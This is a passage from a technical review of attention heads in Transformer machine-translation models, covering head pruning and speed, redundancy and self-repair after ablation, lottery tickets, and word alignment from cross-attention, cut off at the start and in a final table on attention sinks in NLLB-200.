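| BERT (classification) | 50% | none | 17.5% in batches of 16 or 64, 1.9% one at a time | |
| Turkish–English, large | 72% of all heads | none | 48% on a GPU | −0.3 |
| English–German student | 75% of encoder heads | none | 12% on a CPU | −0.1 |
| English–German, 12 encoder layers | about 80% of encoder heads | none | 1% on a GPU, 3% on a CPU | −0.1 |
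| The same model against a standard base model | about 80% of encoder heads | simpler decoder, different number of layers | 84% on a GPU, 109% on a CPU | +0.3 |
| English–German student, 12 encoder layers | 48% | 63% of feed-forward connections removed | 51% on a CPU | −0.3 |

The BERT figures are from Michel and colleagues, and the next two rows are from Behnke and Heafield's 2020 study. The Turkish–English result is the best evidence that removing heads alone can make translation much faster. The pruned model translated the test set in 31.55 seconds, down from 46.75, although it had only 5% fewer parameters.

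The figures of 84% and 109% from Hsu and colleagues are easy to misread as a benefit of head pruning. They made four changes to a base model, one after another, and measured the speed after each:

- Replacing the decoder's self-attention with a simple recurrent unit made the model 14% faster on a GPU and 12% faster on a CPU than the original.
- Removing the decoder's feed-forward networks brought the gains to 28% and 49%.
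- Changing from six encoder and six decoder layers to twelve and one brought them to 82% and 103%.
- Pruning the heads brought them to 84% and 109%.

Head pruning therefore contributed very little to the speedup, but it shrank the model from 56 million parameters to 46 million. The encoder in this version went from 96 heads to 18. The 78 removed heads had about 131,000 weights each, or 10.2 million in total, which accounts for the whole reduction.

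A plausible explanation for the difference between the two studies is that only one removed heads from the decoder. The encoder processes the source sentence once, with all its tokens in parallel, while the decoder runs again for every token it writes. The Turkish–English model also lost most of its decoder heads, each of which had taken time at every step. Hsu and colleagues removed heads only from the encoder, after replacing the decoder's self-attention.

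In their 2021 study, Behnke and Heafield used a group lasso, which puts the penalty on the weights themselves. It adds

$$\lambda\sum_{g}\sqrt{d_g}\,\lVert w_g\rVert_2$$

to the loss, where $w_g$ is a group of $d_g$ weights, such as a row of a matrix or a whole head. The norm $\lVert w_g\rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, and penalising it pushes all the weights in a group towards zero together. The 51% gain in the table came from removing heads and feed-forward connections at the same time, so it can't be credited to heads.

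Two of their competition models come closer to isolating the effect of heads. Both started from the same student with 12 encoder layers, which took 19.2 seconds on a test set. One lost 75% of its feed-forward connections but only 3% of its heads, and took 14.5 seconds. The other lost 73% of its connections and 68% of its heads, and took 11.6 seconds. Removing most of the heads made the model about 25% faster, but its BLEU scores were 0.7 and 0.9 points lower on the two test sets. This speedup is far larger than the 3% that Hsu and colleagues measured on a CPU, probably because the decoders in these small students needed much less computation, so the encoder took up a larger share of the running time.

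Pruning also lengthens training. Behnke and Heafield's 2020 student model needed 620,000 updates with 81% of its encoder heads removed, compared with 475,000 for the unpruned version. The extra training is worthwhile for a translation service that trains a model once and runs it many times. Later research on speed goes beyond pruning heads. *Structural pruning for speed in neural machine translation*, a dissertation that builds on the group lasso work, adjusts the penalty for each layer during training to reduce the number of layers.

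## Why attending, mattering and being removable can differ

The two pruning studies of 2019 seem to disagree. Michel and colleagues could remove only about 20% of a translation model's heads before quality noticeably fell, while Voita and colleagues removed 79% of the encoder heads and lost 0.15 BLEU. The table gives results for a closer comparison. Behnke and Heafield estimated the losses at 40% and 60% from the 2019 results.

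| Study | Heads open to removal | Share removed | Further training | BLEU change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michel and colleagues | all types | 20% | none | not noticeable |
| Michel and colleagues | all types | 40% | none | about −3 |
| Michel and colleagues | all types | 60% | none | about −10 |
| Michel and colleagues | encoder only | 80% | none | about −6 |
| Voita and colleagues | all types | 60% | whole model | −0.24 |
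| Voita and colleagues | encoder only | 79% | encoder only | −0.15 |

Further training seems to account for most of the gap. When about four fifths of the encoder heads were removed, the model with fixed weights lost about 6 points, while the one whose encoder was trained further lost 0.15. The type of attention explains some of the rest, because removing encoder heads does less harm than removing cross-attention heads. Results for the encoder alone therefore look better than results for the whole model.

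Model size should have had the opposite effect. Behnke and Heafield trained large English–German models with 16, 8, 4 and 2 heads per attention part, keeping head size fixed, and these scored 30.1, 30.4, 29.8 and 29.5 on average. So the large model that Michel and colleagues pruned, with 16 heads per part, probably had more heads to spare than a base model with eight. The allowed loss also differed slightly between the two studies, but a few tenths of a point can't explain much when the curves differ by several points.

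The 20% is therefore the share of heads that can be removed from a finished model without further training, while the 79% is the share that can be removed from an encoder with further training. But further training doesn't guarantee a good result, since Behnke and Heafield had larger losses with the same gates.

### What a removable head may still be doing

Some of the removed heads may have had duplicates, so neither figure shows that they were idle. Tests on single heads can't detect this duplication. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, trace the problem to the assumption that removing head A has the same effect whether or not head B is present. When two heads duplicate each other, they are important as a pair, which no ranking of single heads can represent.

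Other components may also behave differently once a head is removed, even if their weights stay the same. The evidence comes from language models. In one much-studied task, a model has to complete a sentence such as "Anna and Tom went to the shop, and Tom gave a book to" with the right name. Heads known as name movers copy "Anna" to the output. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) summarises findings that when researchers ablate these heads, a backup head starts to copy the name, and the heads that normally suppress it have less effect. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that whole layers compensate in a similar way. When a language model was recalling facts, knocking out one attention layer made another contribute more.

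*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) extends this to single heads on ordinary text. The experiment replaced a head's output with that head's output on other text and measured the effect on the 2% of tokens where the head had contributed most directly. In several models, many later layers compensated for the change, but the compensation was partial and noisy, and it varied from head to head.

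Part of the repair comes from layer normalisation, which rescales each vector to a standard length. Suppose a head adds 3 in one direction and the rest of the model adds 4 at right angles to it. The vector has length 5, so the rest of the model contributes 4/5 = 0.8 after normalisation. Without the head, the length is 4 and the same contribution becomes 1.0. If the other components also raise the right answer's score, they now raise it more. Encoder-decoder translation models normalise after every sublayer, so the same should happen there, although none of these studies tested one.

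*The Hydra Effect* describes compensation as surprising, because a language model never loses a layer in normal use and spare capacity for that event seems to waste parameters. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* makes it less puzzling by attributing some of the apparent repair to opposition already present in the intact model. If a head raises a word's score by 5 and a later component that responds to the head lowers it by 2, ablating the head removes both effects. The score then falls by 3 instead of 5, as if something had made up the missing 2. In the name task, all seven heads that fitted the paper's proposed law were counterweights of this kind. On this account, the drop after ablation is still a fair measure of how much the model depends on the head, but a poor measure of how much the head itself contributes.

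The model can also lose an ability without much change in its test score. Suppose that one sentence in ten contains an ambiguous pronoun, and that without a certain head the model gets a tenth of these pronouns wrong. In 100 sentences of 20 words, that is one wrong word in 2,000, which would hardly change the BLEU score. Negation was a similar case in the experiments with fixed attention patterns.

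### Removing heads at random

If translation depends mainly on a few specialised heads, removing heads at random should be much worse than removing them selectively. Budhraja, Pande and colleagues (2020) tested this in *On the weak link between importance and prunability of attention heads*, using base Transformers that translated from English into Russian and German. They switched off a random subset of the 144 heads, trained the model for another 30 epochs, and averaged the scores over three such subsets.

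Removing 60% of the heads lowered the score by 0.15 points for Russian and 0.07 for German. Removing 87%, which left one head in each attention part, lowered it by only 1.62 and 1.03. Removing 25% raised the scores by 0.50 and 0.24. These gains may come from the extra 30 epochs of training, since the paper doesn't mention giving the unpruned models the same. If the unpruned models didn't get this training, the true losses from pruning are somewhat larger than the reported ones.

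Voita and colleagues had trained the same kind of model on the same amount of English–Russian text, so the two studies are fairly easy to compare. The table gives the change in BLEU from each study's full model, which scored 29.6 in the 2019 study and 29.09 in the 2020 one.

| Heads removed | Trained gates (2019) | Random, then further training (2020) | Small model from scratch (2019) |
|---|---|---|---|
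| 60% | −0.24 | −0.15 | −0.65 |
| 75% | −0.54 | −0.87 | −1.04 |
| 81–82% | −0.70 | −1.12 | −1.19 |

At 60%, choosing at random works as well as training the gates. Beyond that, the gates are better by 0.3 to 0.4 points, which is more than the standard deviation of about 0.2 between random subsets.

The gates had a larger advantage in a second, stricter experiment. Budhraja and colleagues split the remaining heads among the three types of attention in almost the same proportions as the 2019 models, but chose them at random within each type. With 60%, 75% and 82% of heads pruned, the losses were 0.61, 1.14 and 1.85 points, more than twice those with gates. So it matters which heads remain, at least when few are left.

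Budhraja and colleagues also compared keeping and removing "important" heads at five levels of pruning, from 25% to 75%. One version of the model kept most of its heads in the layers that the 2019 study had found important, and the other removed most of them from those layers. The two versions' scores never differed by more than 0.40 points, and the version that lost the important heads did better at two of the five levels. The researchers conclude that interpreting heads "does not strongly inform pruning".

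That conclusion is broader than the experiment supports, because "important" here refers to a head's location. The experiment had no condition that selectively kept or removed the positional, syntactic and rare-word heads. Random pruning is also a weak test of roles that several heads share. If four heads have the same role, removing 60% of all heads at random eliminates all four only about 13% of the time (0.6⁴). At 87% removal, the figure is about 57%. This would explain why random pruning is nearly harmless at first and damaging later, even if the roles are essential.

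The rare-word head is harder to reconcile with the 2019 account. If the 2020 models had a single dominant head of this kind, as all the 2019 models did, randomly pruning 60% of heads would have removed it more often than not, but the average loss was tiny. Either another part of the model took over its job during the additional training, or the job matters little for BLEU.

Budhraja and colleagues looked for signs of the remaining heads taking over from pruned ones, although only in BERT. During training after pruning, the weights of the remaining heads changed by similar amounts in every layer, with differences of less than 10%. They infer that all the remaining heads compensate about equally. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect, since equal changes in weights needn't have equal effects, and the measurement leaves out the feed-forward networks, which could also compensate.

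Voita and colleagues' pruning results are still convincing evidence that the roles matter. Their gates could close on any encoder head, yet every role survived when only 17 heads were left, and there would be no reason to expect this otherwise. The results are less convincing about particular heads, because some roles moved to other heads during pruning, and random pruning shows that a model can recover from losing most of its original heads. It therefore seems that models rely heavily on specialised functions, but that heads other than the ones that had them at the end of normal training can also perform them. Neither study ran a direct test, which would remove the specialised heads from one copy of a model and an equal number of other heads from a second copy, then train both further.

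### Heads as lottery tickets

A small model trained from scratch did worse than a pruned model of the same size, so heads that can be removed after training may still have been useful during it. Under the lottery ticket hypothesis, a removable head would have improved the odds that some heads started with weights that train well, even though it turned out not to be one of them.

Yu, Edunov and colleagues (2019), in *Playing the Lottery with Rewards and Multiple Languages*, found winning tickets in translation Transformers by removing individual weights. In each round they trained the model, removed the 20% of the remaining weights that were closest to zero, and reset the others to their values from early in training. The share removed after $k$ rounds is

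$$r_k=1-(1-0.2)^k$$

which comes to 67% after five rounds. With a third of its weights, a large English–German model scored 28.9, against 29.2 for the full model. Networks with equally few weights but new random starting values did worse. Removing all the weights in one round, or resetting them to the very beginning of training, also gave worse results. This may be why an earlier study of Transformers had found no advantage for winning tickets.

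The starting weights may matter mainly for their signs. In *Successfully Applying the Stabilized Lottery Ticket Hypothesis to the Transformer Architecture*, Brix, Bahar and Ney (2020) removed half the weights of an English–German base model, reset the rest and trained it from there. It scored 26.6, close to the full model's 26.8. When they gave all the remaining weights in each layer the same magnitude and kept only their original signs, the model scored 26.7. With random signs, it scored 24.6. Brix and colleagues note that a study of other large networks reached the opposite conclusion about signs, so the result may not be general.

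These experiments bear only indirectly on attention heads, because a network can lose two thirds of its individual weights and still have all 144 heads, each with fewer connections. When Behnke and Heafield pruned whole heads instead, keeping the original starting weights improved on new ones by at most 0.4 BLEU. The random starting weights may therefore influence which heads become specialised, but the evidence suggests they have only a modest effect on translation quality.

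### A theory in which most heads are redundant

Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Specialization of softmax attention heads*, analyse an attention layer simple enough to solve mathematically, in which heads become both specialised and redundant. Each input is a sequence of tokens, and all but one of them are pure noise. The relevant token also contains a signal, which is a weighted sum of $F$ hidden features:

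$$\hat{k}=\sum_{f=1}^{F}\theta_f\,k_f^{*}$$

The features $k_f^{*}$ are the same in every sequence, while the weights $\theta_f$ vary. The task is to output the relevant token. Each of the $H$ heads has one learned vector $k_h$ for scoring the tokens in the sequence $X$, and the layer averages the heads' outputs:

$$\hat{y}(X)=\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathrm{softmax}(Xk_h)^{T}X$$

At the start of training, all the heads move together towards the average signal. They diverge later and learn features one after another, starting with those that vary most. The time before they diverge grows with the logarithm of the number of dimensions. Michel and colleagues saw a similar sequence in a real translation model, where heads seemed about equally important for the first two epochs and unequal later.

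Sagitova and colleagues then pruned the trained heads greedily and rescaled the output to make up for the missing ones. They could remove about $H-F$ heads without a significant loss, leaving roughly one for each of the $F$ features. With eight heads and three features, for example, about five would be removable.

With the ordinary softmax, the remaining heads learn mixtures of features, such as "feature 1 plus feature 2" and "feature 1 minus feature 2", rather than one feature each. The softmax also makes redundant heads mildly harmful in this model. Its weights add up to 1, so a head has to attend to something even when no token matches what it detects. If the signal sometimes points in one direction and sometimes in the opposite direction, a head that detects the first direction will attend to noise whenever the signal points in the second.

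A variant called softmax-1 allows a head to switch itself off. It gives token $\ell$ the weight

$$\frac{v\,e^{\chi_{h\ell}}}{e^{b_h}+\sum_{\ell'}e^{\chi_{h\ell'}}}$$

where $\chi_{h\ell}$ is the score that head $h$ gives to the token, and $b_h$ and $v$ are learned. For two noise tokens with scores of 0, the ordinary softmax gives weights of 0.5 each. With $e^{b_h}=8$ and $v=1$, softmax-1 gives them 0.1 each. Heads trained this way were more specialised. Once Sagitova and colleagues had removed the spare heads, removing any more did greater damage than with the ordinary softmax, and the damage varied more from run to run.

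This may help explain why translation models tolerate random pruning so well. They use the ordinary softmax, and if their heads also learn mixtures, few heads will be indispensable. But the comparison is loose, because the theoretical model has one layer, no residual connection and no feed-forward network, and its pruning experiment involves no further training. Nobody knows how many hidden features translation requires, so the theory can't predict how many heads can be removed from a real Transformer.

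### Forcing heads to attend to a pronoun's antecedent

A head can also attend to the right word without measurably affecting the translation. The 2018 study of Russian pronouns found that strong attention to the context was an unreliable sign of benefit. In *Analyzing the Attention Heads for Pronoun Disambiguation in Context-aware Machine Translation Models*, Mąka, Semerci and colleagues (2024) went further by changing the attention of individual heads.

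English "it" becomes "er", "sie" or "es" in German, depending on the gender of its antecedent, the German noun it refers to. Mąka and colleagues studied two older encoder-decoder models, OPUS-MT with 144 heads and a version of NLLB-200 with 576. They trained both models further on talks, with preceding sentences as context. They measured accuracy by how often a model gave the correct translation a higher probability than versions with the wrong pronoun. The test used 12,000 German examples and 14,000 French ones.

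At the point where a model has to deal with the pronoun, they forced one head to put a chosen share $C$ of its attention on the antecedent, usually 1% or 99%. They did this by replacing the head's raw score for each antecedent token with

$$\tilde{H}=\log\left(\frac{C}{n(1-C)}\sum_{k}e^{H_k}\right)$$

where $n$ is the number of antecedent tokens and the sum covers all the other tokens, whose scores $H_k$ stay the same. Suppose the antecedent is one token and the exponentials of the other scores add up to 10. For $C=0.99$, the exponential of the new score is 990, and the antecedent gets 990/1,000 of the attention.

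If the model uses a head to choose pronouns, forcing the head's attention to the antecedent down to 1% should lower accuracy. For many heads that normally attended to the antecedent, it did not. In NLLB-200, at least four encoder heads linked the English pronoun to its antecedent during translation into French, and one did during translation into German, but changing them had no effect. However, some heads that normally did not attend to the antecedent raised accuracy by 2 to 3 points when forced to attend to it.

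The head with the largest effect was in the self-attention of OPUS-MT's last decoder layer. It connects the pronoun to the point in the German text where the model produced the antecedent. Forcing this attention to 1% lowered accuracy by more than 10 percentage points, and forcing it to 99% raised accuracy by more than 5. The connection makes sense because the pronoun's gender depends on the German noun, not the English one. However, the test supplied a correct German translation of the context, so the head may be less useful when a model has to rely on its own earlier output.

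Mąka and colleagues suggest that the heads that attend without effect are important for other tasks. Duplication is another possibility, since the main experiment changed only one head at a time. They did test pairs of the most responsive heads, forcing both to 99% and calculating how much the gains overlapped:

$$O=\frac{(g_1+g_2)-g_{12}}{g_1+g_2}$$

Here $g_1$ and $g_2$ are the gains in accuracy from each head alone and $g_{12}$ is the gain from both together. If two heads gain 5 and 3 points separately and 7 together, the overlap is 1/8, or 12.5%. The measured overlaps were typically below 20% for German and between 15% and 26% for French, so these heads mostly complement each other. But the test leaves out heads that had no effect on their own, which are the most likely to have duplicates.

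The gains at 99% mean that normal training left a useful head underused. To make the change permanent, Mąka and colleagues trained only that head's query and key weights on 8,347 examples with pronouns to reproduce the forced attention scores. The table shows the results for the most responsive head of OPUS-MT.

| Context sentences | Accuracy before | Forced to 99% | After training the head | BLEU on talks, before and after |
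|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.46% | 87.17% | 86.42% | 32.42, 32.39 |
| One | 78.35% | 83.53% | 82.08% | 34.40, 34.50 |
| Three | 79.08% | 86.28% | 82.04% | 34.59, 34.58 |

The row without context covers only examples whose antecedent is in the same sentence. In that row, training recovered most of the gain from forcing, but with three context sentences it recovered less than half. This may be because only a fifth of the training examples had an antecedent two or more sentences back.

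In the model without context, the number of pronoun errors fell by more than a quarter, while BLEU on the talks changed by 0.03. An equally large rise in pronoun errors would probably change BLEU just as little, so a pruning study that relied on BLEU could report no damage after removing heads like this one.

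## Cross-attention heads and word alignment

Pruning cross-attention lowers translation quality much more than pruning self-attention does. Michel and colleagues cut one layer at a time to its single best head. Doing this to the last decoder layer's cross-attention lowered BLEU by 13.56 points, while no other cut lowered it by more than 1.55. The table shows the changes in BLEU on a second test set, which they had not used to choose the heads.

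| Layer | Encoder self-attention | Cross-attention | Decoder self-attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.96 | +0.02 | +0.03 |
| 2 | −0.57 | +0.09 | −0.13 |
| 3 | −0.45 | −0.42 | 0.00 |
| 4 | −0.30 | −0.60 | −0.31 |
| 5 | −0.32 | −2.75 | −0.66 |
| 6 | −0.67 | −18.89 | −0.03 |

Michel and colleagues also pruned each attention type separately, without further training. Translation quality collapsed once they removed more than 60% of the cross-attention heads. When they kept only 20% of the heads in either encoder or decoder self-attention, the model still scored around 30 BLEU, about 6 points below the full model. Weiqiu You and colleagues got fairly good translations from models with a single learned cross-attention head, but they trained those models with one head from the start.

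Voita and colleagues pruned heads with trained gates, which removed encoder heads first. With 75 of its 144 heads left, the news model kept 29% of its encoder heads, 65% of its decoder self-attention heads and 63% of its cross-attention heads. With 26 left, it kept 10%, 19% and 25%. The gap between cross-attention and decoder self-attention was larger on subtitles, where the model with 104 heads left kept 96% of its cross-attention heads but only 65% of its decoder self-attention heads. Subtitles are short, so the decoder has less earlier text to attend to.

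The difference between encoder attention and cross-attention makes sense. Many encoder heads attend to neighbouring tokens, and fixed patterns can do that nearly as well. But cross-attention has to find the right source word, whose position varies from sentence to sentence.

*Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation* (2026) reports experiments that added attribution scores, which estimate how much each token contributed to a prediction, to a model's attention weights. Some kinds of score were highly effective in the encoder, but in cross-attention they rarely improved translation and often made it worse. The paper calls cross-attention "substantially more brittle". It also offers the narrower explanation that the scores correspond to one fixed translation, so they no longer match once the model generates a different one.

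### Which decoder layers keep their heads

In the decoder, the gates kept self-attention heads mostly in the lower layers and cross-attention heads mostly in the higher ones. Voita and colleagues conclude that the lower layers mainly model the target language, while the higher layers mainly bring in information from the source sentence. In the opening example, the lower layers would represent that a German noun should follow "Die", and the higher layers would supply the noun's meaning, "cats".

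Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at Transformer Attention for Multilingual Translation*, provide some support for the first half of this. They trained one base-size Transformer to translate between English and German, French or Romanian, tuned it for each of the six directions, and pruned it with the same kind of gates. Two decoder self-attention heads, both in the first layer, attended mainly to the previous position in all six directions. Among the decoder self-attention heads that tracked grammatical relations, the heavier pruning kept 18 of the 25 in the four middle layers but removed all five in the last layer and the two in the first.

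The second half of the conclusion is too simple, because cross-attention heads in the lower layers also attend to the source quite precisely. Researchers at first compared these heads with the wrong target word.

### Measuring alignment

The usual measure is again the alignment error rate, $1-(|A\cap S|+|A\cap P|)/(|A|+|S|)$, where $A$ holds the model's links, $S$ the sure human links and $P$ all the human links. Suppose the annotators of "The cats slept" and "Die Katzen schliefen" are sure about cats–Katzen and slept–schliefen, and mark The–Die as possible. A model that links "Die" to "cats" and gets the other two words right has three links. Two of them are in both $S$ and $P$, so the error rate is 1 − (2 + 2)/(3 + 2) = 0.2, or 20%.

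Linking "Die" to "The" instead would lower the rate to 1 − (2 + 3)/(3 + 2) = 0. Leaving "Die" unlinked would also give 1 − (2 + 2)/(2 + 2) = 0. Omitting a link that the annotators were unsure about therefore does not raise the rate.

To get word alignments from a Transformer, researchers usually average the attention weights over the heads in one decoder layer, then link each target word to the source word with the highest average at the step that predicts the target word. Garg, Peitz and colleagues did this for each layer of a base-size model in *Jointly Learning to Align and Translate with Transformer Models* (2019). From German into English, the alignment error rate was between 90% and 95% in the first three layers and fell to 32.6% in the fifth. The fifth layer was also the best for Romanian–English and English–French. Garg and colleagues took these results to mean that the first layers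 concentrate on representing the target sentence so far, much as Voita and colleagues had concluded from pruning.

### Lower layers align the word already written

In *Accurate Word Alignment Induction from Neural Machine Translation*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2020) found a better explanation for the high error rates. When the decoder predicts "Katzen", its input is "Die", the previous word. If the cross-attention falls on "The" at this step, it correctly aligns the input word "Die", but the usual method links the predicted word "Katzen" to "The". At the next step, the method links "schliefen" to "cats". With these two links and no others, the error rate is 1 − 0/(2 + 2), or 100%.

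Chen and colleagues therefore took the links for each target word from the next decoding step, when that word is the decoder's input. The table shows the error rates for German–English. The columns come from two models, so the pattern across layers is more informative than the exact values.

| Decoder layer | Aligning the word about to be written (Garg and colleagues) | Aligning the word just written (Chen and colleagues) |
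|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 91.0% | 22.7% |
| 3 | 94.5% | 20.9% |
| 4 | 41.2% | 55.7% |
| 5 | 32.6% | 80.5% |
| 6 | 56.3% | 81.5% |

The lower layers align the word just generated, and the higher layers align the next one. Something similar might explain why the attention weights in Koehn and Knowles's recurrent German–English model all seemed to be one position off.

When Chen and colleagues merged the links from models for both translation directions, the shift lowered the error rate from 28.1% to 17.9% for German–English and from 16.0% to 6.6% for French–English. GIZA++, a dedicated aligner, scored 17.8% and 6.1%. For Chinese–English, a more distant pair, the shift lowered the rate from 28.9% to 20.2%, compared with 18.5% for GIZA++. Ordinary attention weights therefore contain alignments about as good as those from a specialised tool.

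Aligning the word just written is easier than aligning the next word, because the decoder already has the first and has yet to choose the second. If one good translation continues with a noun and another with a verb, the attention weights at that step are the same whichever the decoder chooses. Chen and colleagues trained small networks to identify the decoder's input word (the one just written) and output word (the next one) from its internal vectors. The networks could identify more than 98% of input words from any layer, but at most 83.5% of output words. A low alignment error rate in the lower layers therefore does not show that these layers matter more for translation.

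The division between layers develops during training. At first, layers 3 and 4 aligned the word just written, while layers 5 and 6 aligned the next one. As translation improved, layer 4 moved towards the next word, and layers 1 and 2 began to align the word just written. Layer 6 got worse at aligning the next word. Chen and colleagues suspect that this alignment became redundant in layer 6 because layer 5 already does it, and that layer 6's attention captures other information.

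When Michel and colleagues pruned cross-attention heads, translation suffered most in the sixth layer, whereas the fifth layer aligns the next word best. These results come from different models, but the comparison suggests that the decoder needs its highest cross-attention heads for more than alignment.

### Alignment heads one by one

Zhang and colleagues tested each cross-attention head separately by comparing its largest weight with human alignments. They counted only content words because words like "the" often have no clear counterpart.

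Four cross-attention heads, all in the first three layers, aligned the word just written with more than 80% accuracy in at least one of the six translation directions, and the highest accuracy was 88%. Another eleven heads, in the third to sixth layers, aligned the next word with about 70% accuracy or more in at least one direction. The best of these were in the fifth layer and reached 83%. The directions mostly shared the same heads, although word order differs between the languages.

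Zhang and colleagues suggest that aligning a word the model has already written gives the decoder more context. Decoder self-attention covers only the text to the left, but the encoder's vector for a source word also carries information about the words to its right. On this account, the lower layers use the source to represent the last written word in its full context, and the higher layers use that representation to predict the next word.

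This also suggests a different explanation for why so few cross-attention heads survive in the lower layers. Aligning a known word is easy, so one good head may be enough. That would fit the findings of Michel and colleagues, whose model performed no worse when they cut cross-attention in either of the first two layers to one head. Having few surviving heads doesn't mean that a layer makes little use of the source.

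Zhang and colleagues propose that heads in the higher layers cooperate by covering different possible continuations. In the fifth layer, at least one of the eight heads pointed to the correct source word for 94% to 97% of content words, but this is not strong evidence of cooperation. From German into English, five heads in that layer had accuracies between 66% and 82%. If their errors were independent, at least one of the five would be right 99.9% of the time, so the heads must often be wrong on the same words.

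Their other evidence comes from tuning the multilingual model for one direction at a time. This improved translation in all six directions. The best head's accuracy for the next word fell in four of them, while the share of words that at least one head in the fifth layer got right rose in five. This is what we would expect if the heads cooperate, but the changes were only one or two percentage points for the heads and less than one for the layer. The hypothesis would explain why the last layers need several heads, but it needs a direct test, such as removing one head at a time and checking which continuations become less likely.

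### Training a head to align

Garg and colleagues turned one head into an alignment head on purpose. They picked an arbitrary cross-attention head in the fifth decoder layer and added a second term to the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_t+\lambda\mathcal{L}_a,\qquad \mathcal{L}_a=-\frac{1}{I}\sum_{i=1}^{I}\sum_{j=1}^{J}G_{ij}\log A_{ij}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_t$ is the translation loss, $A_{ij}$ is the head's attention from target token $i$ to source token $j$, and $I$ and $J$ are the lengths of the target and source sentences. The labels $G_{ij}$ come from a set of alignments. $G_{ij}$ is 1 if source token $j$ is the only one aligned to target token $i$, and if $n$ source tokens are aligned to it, each gets $1/n$. In the earlier example, the head put 0.67 of its attention on "cats" when predicting "Katzen", which adds −log 0.67, or 0.40, to the sum. An attention weight of 0.95 would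 add only 0.05. The best value of $\lambda$ was 0.05.

Human alignments are expensive, so the first labels came from the average attention of an ordinary model's fifth layer. Training on them lowered the German–English error rate from 32.6% to 25.4%. A small set of clean labels seems to have been enough for a model to improve on its own alignments. When Garg and colleagues merged the links from both translation directions in a larger model, 94% of the remaining links were correct, although they covered only 30% of the human ones.

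Giving the alignment head the whole target sentence lowered the error rate further, to 20.2%. The decoder ran twice on each training example, once with the usual mask for the translation loss and once without it for the alignment loss. Replacing the labels with the output of GIZA++ lowered the error rate to 16.0%, better than the 18.9% of GIZA++ itself. A head with access to the full sentence is useful for aligning finished translations, but it doesn't show what an ordinary decoder can align while it is still generating the translation.

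Training a head to align words well hardly changed translation quality. In the larger model, the German–English alignment error rate fell from 66.8% to 17.5%, while BLEU stayed at 33.1. From English into German, BLEU went from 28.7 to 28.8. The model may already have had the alignment information from other heads, or it may have made little use of the trained one.

Alignment can get worse as a model trains. In the ordinary version of the larger English–German model, the error rate rose from a low of 42.7% in the fifth epoch to 66.5% in the finished model. Part of this rise may reflect a weakness in the measurement, since raw attention weights can be misleading about which words a head uses.

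### When a large weight means little

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, start from the formula for a head's output. A head multiplies each attention weight $\alpha_{ij}$ by a transformed version of the source vector $x_j$ and adds up the results:

$$y_i=\sum_{j}\alpha_{ij}f(x_j),\qquad f(x)=(xW^{V}+b^{V})W^{O}$$

Here $b^V$ is a learned constant, and $W^O$ is the head's own block of the output matrix. Source token $j$ contributes the vector $\alpha_{ij}f(x_j)$, so Kobayashi and colleagues measure that vector's length, $\lVert\alpha_{ij}f(x_j)\rVert$, instead of the weight alone. For example, if a head puts 0.8 of its attention on the end-of-sentence marker and 0.2 on "cats", and the transformed vectors $f(x_j)$ have lengths of 0.1 and 2, the contributions have lengths of 0.08 and 0.4. "Cats" therefore contributes five times as much as the marker,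 even though it has a quarter of the attention weight.

The marker in their German–English models did receive heavy weights and have short vectors. Their norm-based method produced better alignments than the weights did. In *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences*, Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2021) tried a simpler correction on the same kind of model. They set the attention to the end marker and the final punctuation mark to zero. The table shows the error rates for the best layer, averaged over five training runs.

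| Method | Aligning the next word | Aligning the word just written |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 47.7% | 29.8% |
| Norms | 41.4% | 25.0% |
| Weights, with the end marker and final punctuation masked | 39.3% | 23.5% |
| The same, with each head weighted by its estimated contribution | 38.5% | 22.1% |

GIZA++ had an error rate of 21.0% on the same test. The uncorrected rates here are much higher than those of Chen and colleagues, who used the same architecture and training data. A likely reason is that Kobayashi and colleagues counted attention to the end marker as a decision not to align the word, while they believe earlier studies left the marker out of the calculation. Error rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare unless the studies treat the marker the same way.

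Kobayashi and colleagues also used the norms to compare heads. Heads with larger contributions tended to align the word just written more accurately (the correlation between contribution and error rate was −0.44). In four of the five training runs, the head with the largest average contribution had an error rate between 23.6% and 25.7%, about as good as the best whole layer, but in the fifth run its error rate was 77.5%. For the next word, the correlation had the opposite sign, which they could not explain.

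The norm is still an incomplete measure of importance. It ignores a vector's direction, so it doesn't account for the fact that two large contributions can cancel each other. Later layers may also not use a contribution, even a large one.

### Attention as an off switch

Ferrando and Costa-jussà argue that the large weights on uninformative tokens have a purpose. If a head puts most of its attention on a token whose value vector is close to zero, it adds almost nothing to the residual connection, and the prediction depends mainly on the target text so far. Translation models therefore seem to learn to switch a head off without the extra term in softmax-1.

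Which token has the near-zero vector is partly accidental. It was the end marker in most of the five training runs, but the final punctuation mark in one. Words that attended to these tokens, or to one of them after an incomplete word, made up 60.6% of the alignment errors for the next word.

After "ladies and", for example, an English speaker can guess "gentlemen" without reading the German source. Ferrando and Costa-jussà added a little noise to the source vectors, then separately to the vectors for the target text so far, and measured how much the probability of the next word changed. For "gentlemen", noise in the target vectors had a large effect, and the cross-attention fell mostly on the final tokens of the source.

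The results by part of speech fit less well. Adpositions, such as "by" and "for", put more than half of their attention on the final tokens 49% of the time, and the preceding verb often does determine them. The figure was 24% for nouns, but only 9% for determiners and 5% for auxiliary verbs. Ferrando and Costa-jussà conclude that function words are more likely to attend to the final tokens, but determiners and auxiliary verbs are exceptions.

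The evidence for an off switch is also indirect, because it comes from observing attention without changing it. A stronger test would block attention to the final tokens during translation and check whether predictions then depend more on the source.

### Attention sinks in NLLB-200

An attention sink is a token that receives a large share of attention without being relevant. Researchers have studied sinks mostly in language models, where the first token is often one. In *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*, Mutisya and Mugane (2026) looked for sinks in the cross-attention of a 600-million-parameter version of NLLB-200. They averaged the attention over all decoder layers, heads and steps for 1,000 English sentences and their translations into four African languages.

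| Source tokens | Swahili | Kikuyu | Somali | Luo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
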